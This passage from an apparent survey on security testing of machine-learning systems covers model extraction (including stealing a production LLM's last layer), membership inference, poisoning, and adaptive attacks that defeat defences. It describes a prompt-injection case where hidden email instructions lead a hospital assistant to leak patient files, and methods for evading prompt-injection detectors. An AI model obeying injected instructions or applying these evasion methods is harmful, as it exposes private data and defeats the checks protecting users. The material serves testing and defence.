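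Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, reported extracting all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons from its labels. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that the experiments on trained networks recovered the signs with a program that could read the network's internal state. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because an attacker who sees only labels would have to estimate this information, and the estimates contain errors. Carlini and colleagues later added a demonstration that used only labels, but on an untrained, artificial network with specially arranged weights.

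Ito and colleagues recover the signs from corners the attacker has already collected. At each corner, they compare the neuron's weights with the directions of the two flat pieces of boundary. The match varies more on the side where the neuron is active, so about 50 corners are usually enough to identify that side. With 50 corners per neuron and exact measurements, the method found 506 of 510 signs in one trained network, while the earlier method found 337. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier method, whose designers used between 100 and 1,000 corners. *Normal Alignment* (2026) proposes another improvement to this step.

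With this method, Ito and colleagues copied four small networks, trained to recognise digits or clothing, from labels alone:

| Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | about 13,500 | about 5 billion | 98.5% and 100.0% |
| 6 | 96 | about 14,100 | about 106 billion | 99.9% and 99.7% |

They recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. They measured agreement on 100,000 images of random noise, so the figures don't show how often the copies agree on pictures of digits or clothes. The recovered weights are stronger evidence, since those of the hidden neurons differed from the true ones by less than 0.00001 after scaling.

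The attack assumes that the network consists entirely of fully connected ReLU layers, that the attacker knows its architecture and can send any numbers as input, and that the network computes with high precision. Shen and colleagues showed that attackers who see raw scores don't need to know the architecture, so keeping it secret is weak protection. The attacker guesses the number of neurons in a layer and then attacks the next layer. For example, if the guess is three too high, the weights recovered from the next layer end in exactly three zeros.

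In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito, Miura and Todo show that a single neuron that is almost always active can stop a label-only attack, because the attacker rarely sees it switch between active and inactive. Such switches are harder to find in deeper networks. They propose recovering the missing weights from the next layer instead.

These attacks currently pose little threat to the hypothetical hospital. The attack in the table that used the fewest queries still needed about 53,000 times as many as the hospital's attacker is allowed to send, and it targeted a network far smaller than a typical X-ray classifier. Pixel brightness also changes in whole steps, so the attacker can't get as close to a corner as the method requires.

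### Stealing the last layer of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered exact information about much larger models by starting from the output. A language model turns the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, $g$, where $h$ is the model's hidden width. Its last layer multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary:

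$$z=Wg$$

The model may output 100,000 scores, but $g$ contains only a few thousand numbers. Every possible list of scores is a combination of the $h$ columns of $W$. If $h$ were 2, all the lists would lie in a plane, and the third would be a combination of the first two. An attacker who collects more than $h$ lists can therefore find the width $h$ by counting how many are independent, a number called the rank.

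Rounding errors make every list look slightly independent of the others, so Carlini and colleagues computed singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. These values drop sharply after the last real direction, so counting the values before the drop gives an estimate of the model's width. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, they counted 2,047 or 2,048. On GPT-2 Small they counted about 757 instead of 768, because that model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

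The same lists reveal the last layer up to a linear transformation. They span the same space as the columns of $W$, so the attacker can compute $WG$ for some unknown $h\times h$ matrix $G$. The attacker can't determine $G$ from the scores, because $WG$ applied to $G^{-1}g$ gives the same scores as $W$ applied to $g$.

Commercial interfaces didn't return full lists of scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the score of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias $B$ to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the token that was already most likely, $R$. If $y_i$ is the log-probability returned for token $i$, its original score relative to $R$ is

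$$z_i-z_R=y_i-y_R-B.$$

Reading the scores of all tokens in a 100,000-token vocabulary this way takes about 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding the width takes fewer queries because it requires the scores of only slightly more than $h$ tokens.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
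| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission and confirmed that all five widths were right. The estimates are for attacks the researchers chose not to carry out. OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layer before it. Still, the result refutes the claim that outsiders cannot learn any parameters of a commercial language model. It also shows that a test must try an interface's features in combination, because the efficient attack needed both the bias and the log-probabilities. Without log-probabilities, the best version took 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25.

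### Distillation as extraction at scale

A company that wants a rival to a commercial language model has no need for its parameters, because it can distil the model instead. If the original gives class $c$ a probability of $p_c$ and the copy gives it $q_c$, the copy's loss on that input is

$$-\sum_c p_c\ln q_c,$$

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the interface returns only labels or text, the company trains on these answers as if people had written them. The copy can have a different architecture, and the method works through any interface that is useful to ordinary customers.

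Choosing inputs carefully reduces the number of queries needed. Tramèr and colleagues trained a rough copy, found the inputs it was least certain about, queried the original on those, and trained the copy again. For two-class linear models that returned only labels, an average of 827 queries produced copies that agreed with the original on over 99% of inputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research that used few resources to build a model with performance similar to GPT-3.5's. Such a copy does certain tasks about as well as the original but may not give the same answers.

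To test its claim, the invented hospital should train four copies on the attacker's 50,000 labelled X-rays. The first should use no answers from the interface, and the others should add 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 answers. If agreement rose from 93% without the interface's answers to 96% with them, the claim would be false, but the interface would account for only three percentage points. The developer of a language model can use a similar control by training the same student model on the same prompts with answers from a different source.

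Outsiders can rarely confirm an accusation of organised distillation, because the provider holds the records of who sent which queries and the accused company holds its own training data. The provider's records may show that hundreds of accounts sent coordinated queries, but not what anybody did with the answers. Similar phrasing in the two models is weak evidence, because a model can pick up another chatbot's phrases from text on the web. An auditor would need to see both companies' records.

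People also disagree about where misuse begins, since the technique is the same whoever uses it. As *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) notes, the methods for stealing a model can also transfer a large model's knowledge to a smaller one. A developer who does this with its own model wrongs nobody. At the other extreme, somebody opens accounts under false names to get around a ban, then trains a competing product. It is harder to judge customers who paid for the answers and used them to train something of their own. The provider can object that they broke its terms, and the customers can reply that the provider itself learned from text whose writers never gave permission. A security test can measure how much a customer gains from the answers, but it can't settle what the customer is entitled to do with them.

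### What the defences assume

Rounding the outputs protects a model only if the attacker needs precise numbers. In the three-feature example, rounding the probabilities to two decimal places changes the recovered weights only from 2, −1 and 0.5 to 1.99, −1.00 and 0.51. Rounding to one decimal place distorts them more, to 1.69, −1.35 and 0.44. But the attacker can search for the input at which the answer changes from 0.4 to 0.5, where the true probability must be 0.45. Rounding therefore forces the attacker to make more queries but doesn't hide the weights. It is even less effective against distillation, which works with labels alone.

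Adding random noise has a similar weakness. If the noise is new each time, the attacker can repeat a query 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the error to about a tenth. If the interface always adds the same noise to the same input, the attacker can send slightly different inputs instead. Noise large enough to prevent this may also mislead the doctors.

Query monitoring depends on an attacker's queries looking unusual and on the provider being able to tell which accounts belong to the same user. The label-only attacks send noise images and long series of almost identical inputs, so a monitor will probably notice them. An attacker who distils the hospital's classifier with real X-rays looks like a busy customer. Query limits fail if the attacker opens many accounts, and Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling all users' records to prevent this creates a privacy risk. They add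 that attackers can often get past existing detectors.

Providers can also stop offering logit bias and log-probabilities together, or replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, though some customers have good uses for the full feature. Another option is to change the model. Carlini and colleagues added random numbers to the last layer of GPT-2 Small to make it look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768. This misleads an attacker about the width but does nothing against distillation.

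A watermark may help the owner prove that a model was copied, though it doesn't prevent copying. The owner makes the model give unusual answers to certain secret inputs and later checks whether a suspected copy gives them too. Suppose there are 20 secret inputs, and an independently trained model has a 10% chance of giving each unusual answer. If those chances are independent, the probability that it gives at least ten of them is about 7 in a million. The owner must be able to query the suspected copy, and the mark must survive the copier's training. If the copier never sends inputs that carry the mark, the copy may not pick it up. Marking more inputs makes that less likely, but the hospital can't mark its patients' X-rays, because each unusual answer would be a wrong diagnosis.

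## Using one attack as a step in another

The invented hospital could pass every test described so far and still be vulnerable to an attacker who combines attacks. Each test gives the attacker only the access that the claim allows, but a successful attack can provide more. For example, an attacker who has copied the classifier can compute gradients on the copy, even though the hospital's interface returns only probabilities.

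Weak evidence can also add up. Suppose an attacker takes two measurements of each X-ray, and on both of them the average member of the training data scores $d$ standard deviations higher than the average non-member. If both measurements follow normal distributions with correlation $\rho$ within each group, the best combination separates the groups by

$$D=d\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

standard deviations. With $d=2$, either measurement alone finds about 14% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Together they find about 40% if they are unrelated, but only 15% if their correlation is 0.9. So a combination helps most when the two attacks pick up different things.

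Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, tried several combinations on image classifiers. These are their results for one network design trained on CIFAR-10:

| Main attack | Helped by | Accuracy alone | Accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Adversarial search | 66.4% | 85.1% |
| Property inference | Adversarial search | 89.0% | 96.0% |
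| Attribute inference | Property inference | 50.0% | 89.4% |
| Membership inference | Property inference | 63.1% | 66.9% |

The largest gain is the least convincing, because much of it may come from repairing a broken baseline. The attribute attack was meant to infer whether a picture showed an animal, but its scores imply that, when used alone, it gave the same answer every time. Property inference estimated the share of animals in the training data, which let the researchers train the attack on a better-balanced set of examples. The baseline is also inconsistent on another network, where the same attack used alone has an accuracy of 90.5% in one comparison and 50.0% in another. Longer chains added little. For example, when an adversarial search helped property inference, which in turn helped attribute inference, accuracy rose only from 89.4% to 90.1%.

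### From a copy to an adversarial example

An attacker can use an extracted model to work out how to change its predictions. In the three-number pneumonia example from the section on copying, the attacker recovered the model's weights, 2, −1 and 0.5, and its constant, −1, with four queries. For a patient with the inputs (1, 0, 0), the model gives a probability of 0.73. The attacker can tell from the weights to lower the first and third inputs and raise the second. Moving each by 0.29 lowers the log-odds by $3.5\times 0.29\approx 1.02$, which brings the probability just below 0.5 and changes the diagnosis. The attacker needs no further queries to find this change and can repeat the calculation for any other patient.

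A copy of a deep network is only approximate, so an image crafted to fool the copy may not fool the original. Wang and Luan credit a 2017 paper by Papernot and colleagues with using copies in this way. The attack's success depends on the copy, and in transfer tests by Mądry and colleagues, a similarly defended copy was far more useful to the attacker than an undefended one. They trained their copies on labelled images instead of querying the original, so their tests cover the transfer step but not the copying step.

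A copy can be useful here even if it fails the test for copying. If the hospital's limit is 95% agreement and the best copy reaches 94%, the hospital's claim about copying still holds. But the attacker only needs gradients that point in roughly the right direction, not agreement on every X-ray. A tester who discards the copy after measuring its agreement will miss this use of it.

One attack can also hinder another. Wang and Luan cite work in which planting a backdoor in a model made the model harder to copy afterwards.

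### Reading membership from the decision boundary

An interface that returns only the predicted class hides the probabilities that most membership attacks use. In 2021 Choquette-Choo and colleagues found a way round this, which Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, describe. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training examples, so changing the label of a member usually takes a larger alteration. The attacker searches for the smallest change $\delta$ that alters the label of the record $x$, and guesses "member" if

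$$\min_{\delta:\,f(x+\delta)\ne f(x)}\|\delta\|_2\ \ge\ \tau,$$

where $f$ is the predicted class and $\tau$ is a threshold the attacker chooses. A search such as HopSkipJumpAttack can estimate this distance from labels alone. It finds an upper bound, because there may be a closer point on the boundary that it missed.

Xue and colleagues propose counting the steps that the search takes instead of measuring the distance. They tested this with a search that uses the model's probabilities, and it did about as well as the best of three simple attacks that use the probabilities directly. Its AUC was 0.738 against one CIFAR-100 classifier, compared with 0.732 for the best simple attack, and 0.891 against another, compared with 0.892. Xue and colleagues write in their introduction that members lie closer to the boundary, but their rule, like the attack by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, is based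 on members lying farther away.

The distance can also help an attacker who sees probabilities, as in the first row of the table above. Liu and colleagues report a much larger effect for an attacker who has the parameters and part of the training data. On photographs of places, the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rose from 0.1% to 49.0%.

These results may not carry over to a well-trained model. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the table was right on 89.6% of its training images but only 67.7% of new ones, a gap that makes membership much easier to detect. Liu and colleagues also got a result that is harder to explain when they attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with differential privacy. Those classifiers did slightly worse on their training images than on new ones, yet adding the distance still raised the accuracy of membership inference from 52.9% to 65.9%. The distance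 may have picked up some difference between the two sets of images that had nothing to do with training. A tester can check this by training a second model on the non-members and seeing whether the distances reverse.

### Poisoning that exposes somebody else

So far, the membership attacker has only observed the model. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr et al., 2022) considers an attacker who can also add records to the training data. To find out whether a certain patient's X-ray is in the set, for example, the attacker adds several copies of it with the wrong diagnosis. If the patient's correctly labelled record is absent, the model learns only the wrong diagnosis for that image, but if the record is present, it pulls the model back towards the right one. The poisoned copies therefore widen the difference between the two cases.

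A small increase in the difference between scores can make a training example much easier to detect. Suppose the scores of shadow models trained with and without an ordinary X-ray from the invented hospital's data differ by one standard deviation on average. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker would detect that the X-ray was used in training 1.8% of the time. If poisoning increased the difference to three standard deviations, the attacker would detect this 46% of the time.

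According to Wen, Liu and colleagues, the attack made membership inference, attribute inference and training-data extraction significantly more effective. Wen, Backes and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks*, offer a partial explanation. They added 16 wrongly labelled copies of each of 50 images to a training set, then estimated how much each original contributed to the trained model's accuracy. The estimate rose for 45 of the 50 images, and the average increase was 53%. They did not measure leakage in this experiment, so it supports their explanation only indirectly.

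The hospital's privacy claim assumes that the attacker can't change the training data. That would no longer hold if the hospital began retraining its classifier on the X-rays and corrected diagnoses that customers send in. Any customer could then try to expose another clinic's patients, and the hospital would have to test the claim again.

### What explanations add

Some services explain a decision by showing the customer a similar case that would have turned out differently. A bank might say that it would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been slightly higher. Such an explanation, called a counterfactual, gives the attacker a point just across the decision boundary, which would otherwise take many queries to find. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, a copy trained with counterfactuals agreed with the original on about 93% of a standard set of census records after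 1,000 queries.

The same explanation can help an attacker infer whether a record was in the training data, because the attacker can use the distance to the counterfactual to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. Against a model trained on home-equity loan applications, this attack identified 5.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, five times as many as guessing would. Against several other models and datasets, it did little better than guessing. Another study added counterfactuals to an attack on recordings of brain activity and raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%.

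To measure how much an explanation contributes to an attack, a tester has to run the same attack with and without it, keeping the attacker's data and number of queries the same. Many of the 25 studies changed other things as well. One attack used explanations to choose which parts of an image to alter, then measured how quickly the model lost confidence. Its AUC was between 0.915 and 0.931 with seven kinds of explanation. But the attack still beat older ones by a wide margin when it altered parts of the image without using an explanation, so repeated querying accounts for some of its success.

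Switching explanations off doesn't remove the risk entirely. An attacker can train a copy of the model, compute explanations on the copy, and use those in the next attack. Explanations already sent to customers may also reveal the inputs behind them. An attacker can submit made-up patient records to learn how the inputs affect the explanation, then obtain a real patient's report and work backwards to the inputs. For linear regression with exact values of one common type of explanation, this recovers the inputs exactly. The patient need not be in the training data, so a membership test would not detect the problem.

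### Filters and agents

The parts of a system around the model can leak information that the model itself doesn't. Debenedetti and colleagues call these leaks privacy side channels in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks any output containing a long passage from the training data. A user can then check whether a passage they already have was in the training data by getting the model to repeat it and seeing if the filter blocks the output. This works even if the model has memorised nothing.

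Such a filter can also help with extraction. An attacker who knows most of a passage may be able to test guesses for the missing part one symbol at a time. An unknown eight-digit patient number would then take at most $8\times 10=80$ guesses, compared with up to 100 million if the attacker had to guess the whole number at once. A test of the model without its filter would miss both attacks, and a test that only counted recited passages would make the filter look like an improvement. The tester should therefore attack the complete system and treat refusals and error messages as part of its output.

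Prompt injection can expose data that was never used for training. Suppose the invented hospital adds an assistant that reads incoming email and can look up patients' files. Hidden instructions in a stranger's message might lead the assistant to copy a file into its reply. An extraction test on the underlying language model would miss this. A prompt injection test with a harmless goal, such as adding an event to a calendar, would show how often the assistant follows a stranger's instructions, but not whether it can reach a file and send it out.

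To test the combined attack, a tester puts invented patient records where the assistant can find them, attacks the assistant through email, and checks whether any of the records' contents reach an outside address. The test should cover every way that information can leave, including web requests and attachments. An attacker needs both access to private files and a way to send their contents out, so removing either one stops the combined attack, no matter how often the assistant obeys the injected instructions.

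### Whether the failures share a cause

If one underlying weakness caused all these failures, a model that did badly on one test should usually do badly on the others. In *ML-Doctor*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2022) ran membership inference, attribute inference, model copying and a form of data reconstruction on the same image classifiers. They found that models that were easier to copy tended to be less vulnerable to membership inference.

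Overfitting is a likely reason. An overfitted model responds differently to its training records than to other records, which helps an attacker work out which records it was trained on. But its behaviour also depends on quirks of those records, which an outsider can't easily reproduce by querying the model with different data. A model that has learned a simple general rule reveals less about individual records and is easier to copy. If a model resists membership attacks, that may therefore be a reason to test more thoroughly whether it can be copied.

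Memorisation has a more precise definition, which Wen, Liu and colleagues take from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. For a training record $x_i$ with label $y_i$, it is

$$\Pr[f(x_i)=y_i\mid x_i\text{ in the training set}]-\Pr[f(x_i)=y_i\mid x_i\text{ removed}],$$

where the probabilities are over repeated training runs. If models get an X-ray right 98% of the time after training on it and 60% of the time otherwise, its memorisation score is 0.38. This is close to what membership inference tries to detect, so it isn't surprising that the two go together. Memorisation also explains why a language model can recite a phone number that appeared in one document, and why wrongly labelled copies of a record can make it easier to detect.

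A record can leak even if its score is zero. Suppose models always diagnose an X-ray correctly, but with a confidence of 99.9% if they trained on it and 95% if they didn't. The label never changes, so the score is zero, but an attacker who sees the probabilities can use the difference to infer whether a model trained on the X-ray. Overconfidence on training data explains some leakage that this definition doesn't cover.

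Memorisation and overconfidence do not explain the other failures very well. An attacker can solve for the weights of a logistic regression whether or not it has memorised anything. The linear classifier with 10,000 pixels was easy to fool because many tiny changes added up, which would happen even if it had learned the best possible weights from unlimited data. An agent that obeys a stranger's email has treated information as instructions. One of these attacks can still be useful in carrying out another, even when their causes differ.

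Wen and colleagues looked for a common cause in the data instead. They estimated how much each record contributed to a model's accuracy by averaging the effect of adding it to many different subsets of the training data. (They used a faster approximation, because the exact calculation requires a new model for every possible subset.) They then compared the most and least valuable records on CIFAR-10:

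| Attack | Most valuable records | Least valuable records |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference at a 1% false-positive rate | 10.2 times as many members found | Baseline |
| Copying with 1,000 queries | Copy is 53.8% accurate | Copy is 33.3% accurate |
| Backdoor using 50 poisoned images | 54.4% of marked images misclassified as intended | 37.7% |
| Data reconstruction | No clear difference | No clear difference |

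Attribute inference, tested on photographs of faces, also showed no consistent pattern. In the copying experiment, the records were the attacker's queries, so the experiment did not test whether the owner of a valuable record is in more danger. It showed that an attacker can use fewer queries by choosing them well, but this advantage disappeared when the attacker queried the CIFAR-10 model with pictures from a different task.

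Valuable records may have seemed more exposed to the membership attack because they were easier to classify. In this study, they tended to have a lower loss and to lie farther from the decision boundary, and the attack labeled a record a member if it was far from the boundary. Some easy pictures would be far from it even if the model had not been trained on them. Wen and colleagues compared high-value and low-value records with the same test images, so their figure of 10.2 mixes the effect of training with how easy the pictures were. When they adjusted other simple attacks for each record's value, the attacks improved, which suggests that difficulty had distorted the results. Comparing models trained with and without each record, as LiRA does, would separate the two effects. Until someone does that, the hospital shouldn't assume that its typical patients are in more danger than a patient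 with a rare implant.

Deleting the most exposed records is unlikely to solve the problem. Carlini and colleagues found that removing the records most vulnerable to membership inference exposed others that had been safe, which they called the privacy onion effect. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues removed the 10,000 most valuable CIFAR-10 images, 99% of the next 10,000 became more valuable.

All these correlations come from models that researchers trained for their experiments. *SecurityNet* (2024) collected 910 image classifiers published by other people and tested copying, membership inference and backdoor detection on them. The results could differ significantly from those on models that researchers had trained themselves. A negative correlation across researchers' own models is therefore no reason for the hospital to skip a test on its classifier.

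### A chain against the hospital's classifier

Suppose the invented hospital's separate tests went well. The best copy agreed with the classifier on 94% of new X-rays, just below the limit of 95%. Square Attack left robust accuracy at 83%, above the promised 80%. A tester now combines the two attacks, within the same budget of 100,000 queries:

1. The tester sends 10,000 of the attacker's own X-rays to the interface and trains a copy on the answers, using the hospital's published architecture and defence.
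2. For each test X-ray, the tester runs PGD on the copy, with the same limit of 4/255 per pixel. This uses no queries.
3. The tester sends the altered X-ray to the real classifier. If the diagnosis is wrong, the attack has succeeded.
4. If it is still right, the tester starts Square Attack from the altered X-ray instead of from the original, and gives it the remaining 89,999 queries.

If the chain reduced robust accuracy to 76%, it would refute the manipulation claim, even though neither separate test did. The tester can reuse one copy for every test X-ray, because each simulated attacker would build it the same way. An X-ray should count as correctly classified only if the chain and all the separate attacks fail on it.

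The tester should then repeat the chain, replacing the copy with a model trained only on the attacker's 50,000 labelled X-rays, without any answers from the interface. If robust accuracy is again about 76%, copying the classifier through its interface gave the attacker nothing beyond what the labelled X-rays and training code already provided, so a stricter query limit aimed at copying wouldn't help.

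The copy can also help with the privacy attack. It wasn't trained on the hospital's patients, so it can serve as a shadow model that shows how difficult an X-ray is for a model trained without it. For the same reason, distances to the copy's decision boundary would reveal little about membership. The attacker has to measure those distances on the real classifier, which takes 5,000 queries per X-ray, so the remaining 90,000 queries are enough for only 18 X-rays.

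This exposes a gap in the hospital's privacy claim, which leaves out how many X-rays the attacker has to judge. An attacker with 100,000 candidates can query each one once, while one interested in 18 particular people can examine each in detail. The hospital should state how many queries it allows per candidate as well as in total, and test both cases.

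## Adapting the attack to the defence

Suppose the invented hospital starts rounding every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before its classifier sees the X-ray. PGD, which used to find errors, now finds none. The rounding may have made the classifier robust, or it may only have broken PGD. To find out which, the tester needs an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that the attacker must design it after the defender has fixed every detail. If the hospital changes its defence, the tester has to adapt the attack again.

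Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe how they attacked 13 published defences, from their first reading of each paper to the attack that worked. Their procedure comes down to four steps:

1. Read the defence's description and code, and work out which part stops the standard attack.
2. Ask whether the model is still vulnerable behind that part.
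3. Write a new objective for the attack that replaces or bypasses that part.
4. Search hard, with many steps, several starting points and more than one search method. If the search fails, use what it shows to revise the guess in step 1.

They kept each attack as close as possible to plain gradient-based search and made it more complicated only when a simpler version failed. It is easier to see what went wrong with a simple attack.

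### A defence that rounds its inputs

Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255. Suppose the hospital rounds it to the nearest multiple of 16, so that 66 and 67 both become 64. A tiny change to a pixel then almost never changes the rounded value the classifier receives, so the gradient is zero. PGD moves each pixel in the direction of its gradient, so it leaves every pixel where it started. Hiding the gradient like this is called gradient masking, and it stops gradient-based attacks without making the model robust.

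The second step is to ask whether the classifier is still vulnerable behind the rounding. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 4. If brightness values are evenly spread, that is enough to push about a quarter of the pixels up to the next level, and each of those jumps by 16. The average change that reaches the classifier is therefore $16\times\tfrac14=4$, the same as without rounding. The linear classifier with 10,000 pixels shows what this does to a score. Changing each pixel by 0.03 lowered its score by 3. If a defence rounds brightness to levels 0.12 apart, about 2,500 pixels can still jump in the harmful direction, and together they lower the score by

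$$2{,}500\times 0.01\times 0.12=3.$$

The attacker now needs to know which way to push each pixel. A program computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the model and computes the loss. The backward pass works back from the loss to the pixels, multiplying by the slope of each operation on the way. Athalye and colleagues keep the real rounding on the forward pass, so the attack always sees the defence's true output. On the backward pass they treat the rounding $g$ as if it had left the image unchanged, which gives it a slope of 1 instead of 0:

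$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\approx\nabla_u L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

They call this backward pass differentiable approximation. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 70, which rounds to 64, and the approximate gradient shows that brightening it would raise the loss. PGD moves it to 71 and then to 72, which rounds to 80. A pixel at 65 can only reach 69, which still rounds to 64, so changing it has no effect. Single steps are often slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more of them than ordinary PGD. The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues approximated both passes for two other defences, the attack became many times less effective or stopped working.

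Athalye and colleagues used the method against a defence for ImageNet classifiers that offered five ways of transforming an image, including rounding and JPEG compression. Its designers had reported over 60% accuracy for the strongest transformations, and the attack reduced this to 0%.

A related defence, thermometer encoding, turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a ramp on the backward pass. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, which the new attack reduced to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model weaker. This happened because the model had trained against an attack that the encoding hindered.

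### Random defences and detectors

Some defences make random choices each time they classify an image, so a gradient computed for one set of choices may be useless for the next. The attacker can average over many:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x),y\big)$$

One defence randomly resized each image and padded its edges. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack and called an attack on a wider range of random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging over the random choices. It reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

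Averaging gradients also works against a deterministic defence with a very jagged loss. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one network that was designed to make gradients useless. Each layer kept only its largest values, so tiny changes to the image made the output jump. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, and robust accuracy fell from a claimed 50% to 0.16%.

Detectors, which try to reject altered images, require a new objective. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of them. For a detector that was separate from the classifier, they treated "altered" as one more class, with the score

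$$(D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_j(x),$$

where $Z_j$ is the classifier's score for class $j$ and $D$ is positive if the detector thinks somebody has altered the image. Suppose the hospital's classifier gives pneumonia a score of 4 and no finding a score of 1. If $D=0.5$, "altered" scores 6 and wins, so the system rejects the X-ray. If $D=-0.5$, it scores 2 and the X-ray gets through. The attacker can now run an ordinary attack on the combined scores, aiming for "no finding". Multiplying by the classifier's own highest score keeps all the scores on a similar scale, which makes the search easier. The detector had caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits that ignored it. The new attack evaded it every time, with changes only slightly larger than before.

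A badly chosen objective can make a weak detector look strong even if the attacker knows all about it. One detector adds random noise to an image and checks how the scores change. If $y$ is the predicted class and $i$ another class, it rejects the image when this sum is too large:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z_i(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big]}_{\text{large if noise changes the prediction}}+\underbrace{z_y(x)-z_i(x)}_{\text{large if the model is very confident}}$$

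PGD pushes an image so far into the wrong class that the second term reveals the attack. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops at the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the prediction, so the first term reveals it. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary picture from another class and altered the image until its scores matched that picture's. The designers had reported catching 71.4% of attacks. With one source of noise, the detector caught 17% of these new attacks, and none after Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over the noise. The designers had also tried averaging over the noise, but with the standard objective.

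### Signs that the attack failed

A tester can often tell from the results that an attack has broken down. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

- A one-step attack finds more errors than an attack with many steps. The longer attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack. Somebody who has the parameters can also run the black-box attack, so the white-box result should be at least as good.
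- Unlimited changes don't reach full success. An attacker who may change everything can replace the image with a picture of something else.
- Random changes find errors where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- Raising the limit on changes doesn't raise the success rate.

The second sign had already appeared in the designers' own results for thermometer encoding. Adversarial images made against another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

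People can also misread these signs. One defence combined many classifiers and had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% when the attacker could change each pixel by half of its full range. At that limit, the grey-square attack described earlier would hold a classifier with ten classes to about 10%. The designers nevertheless took the fall in accuracy at higher limits as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues found that a series of logarithms and exponentials in the code made the gradients numerically unstable. When they removed these operations and changed the loss, accuracy at a limit of 0.031 fell from a claimed 57% to below 20%. They then aimed the attack at each wrong class in turn, with five starting points for each, and accuracy fell below 5%.

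The absence of all five signs is much weaker evidence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had started to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues had given the same warning when they published the list. Tramèr and colleagues completely evaded the noise-based detector, even though they saw no clear warning signs in its published evaluation.

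### What happened to published defences

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference whose designers claimed, without proof, that they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking. The other two were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it, and neither lost more accuracy than its designers had reported.

By 2020 designers tested nearly every new defence against an adaptive attack, yet Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they examined. Many designers had reused an attack that worked against an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every published defence fails. But they chose them before knowing the outcome and reported every result. All the designers who replied to them accepted that the attacks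 worked.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on language-model agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, testing eight defences on 100 tasks. To get past detectors, they searched for text that minimised a weighted sum of two losses, one for controlling the agent and one for evading the detector, much as Carlini and Wagner had done for images. One detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on another.

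In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using automated searches and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security 2026 conference.

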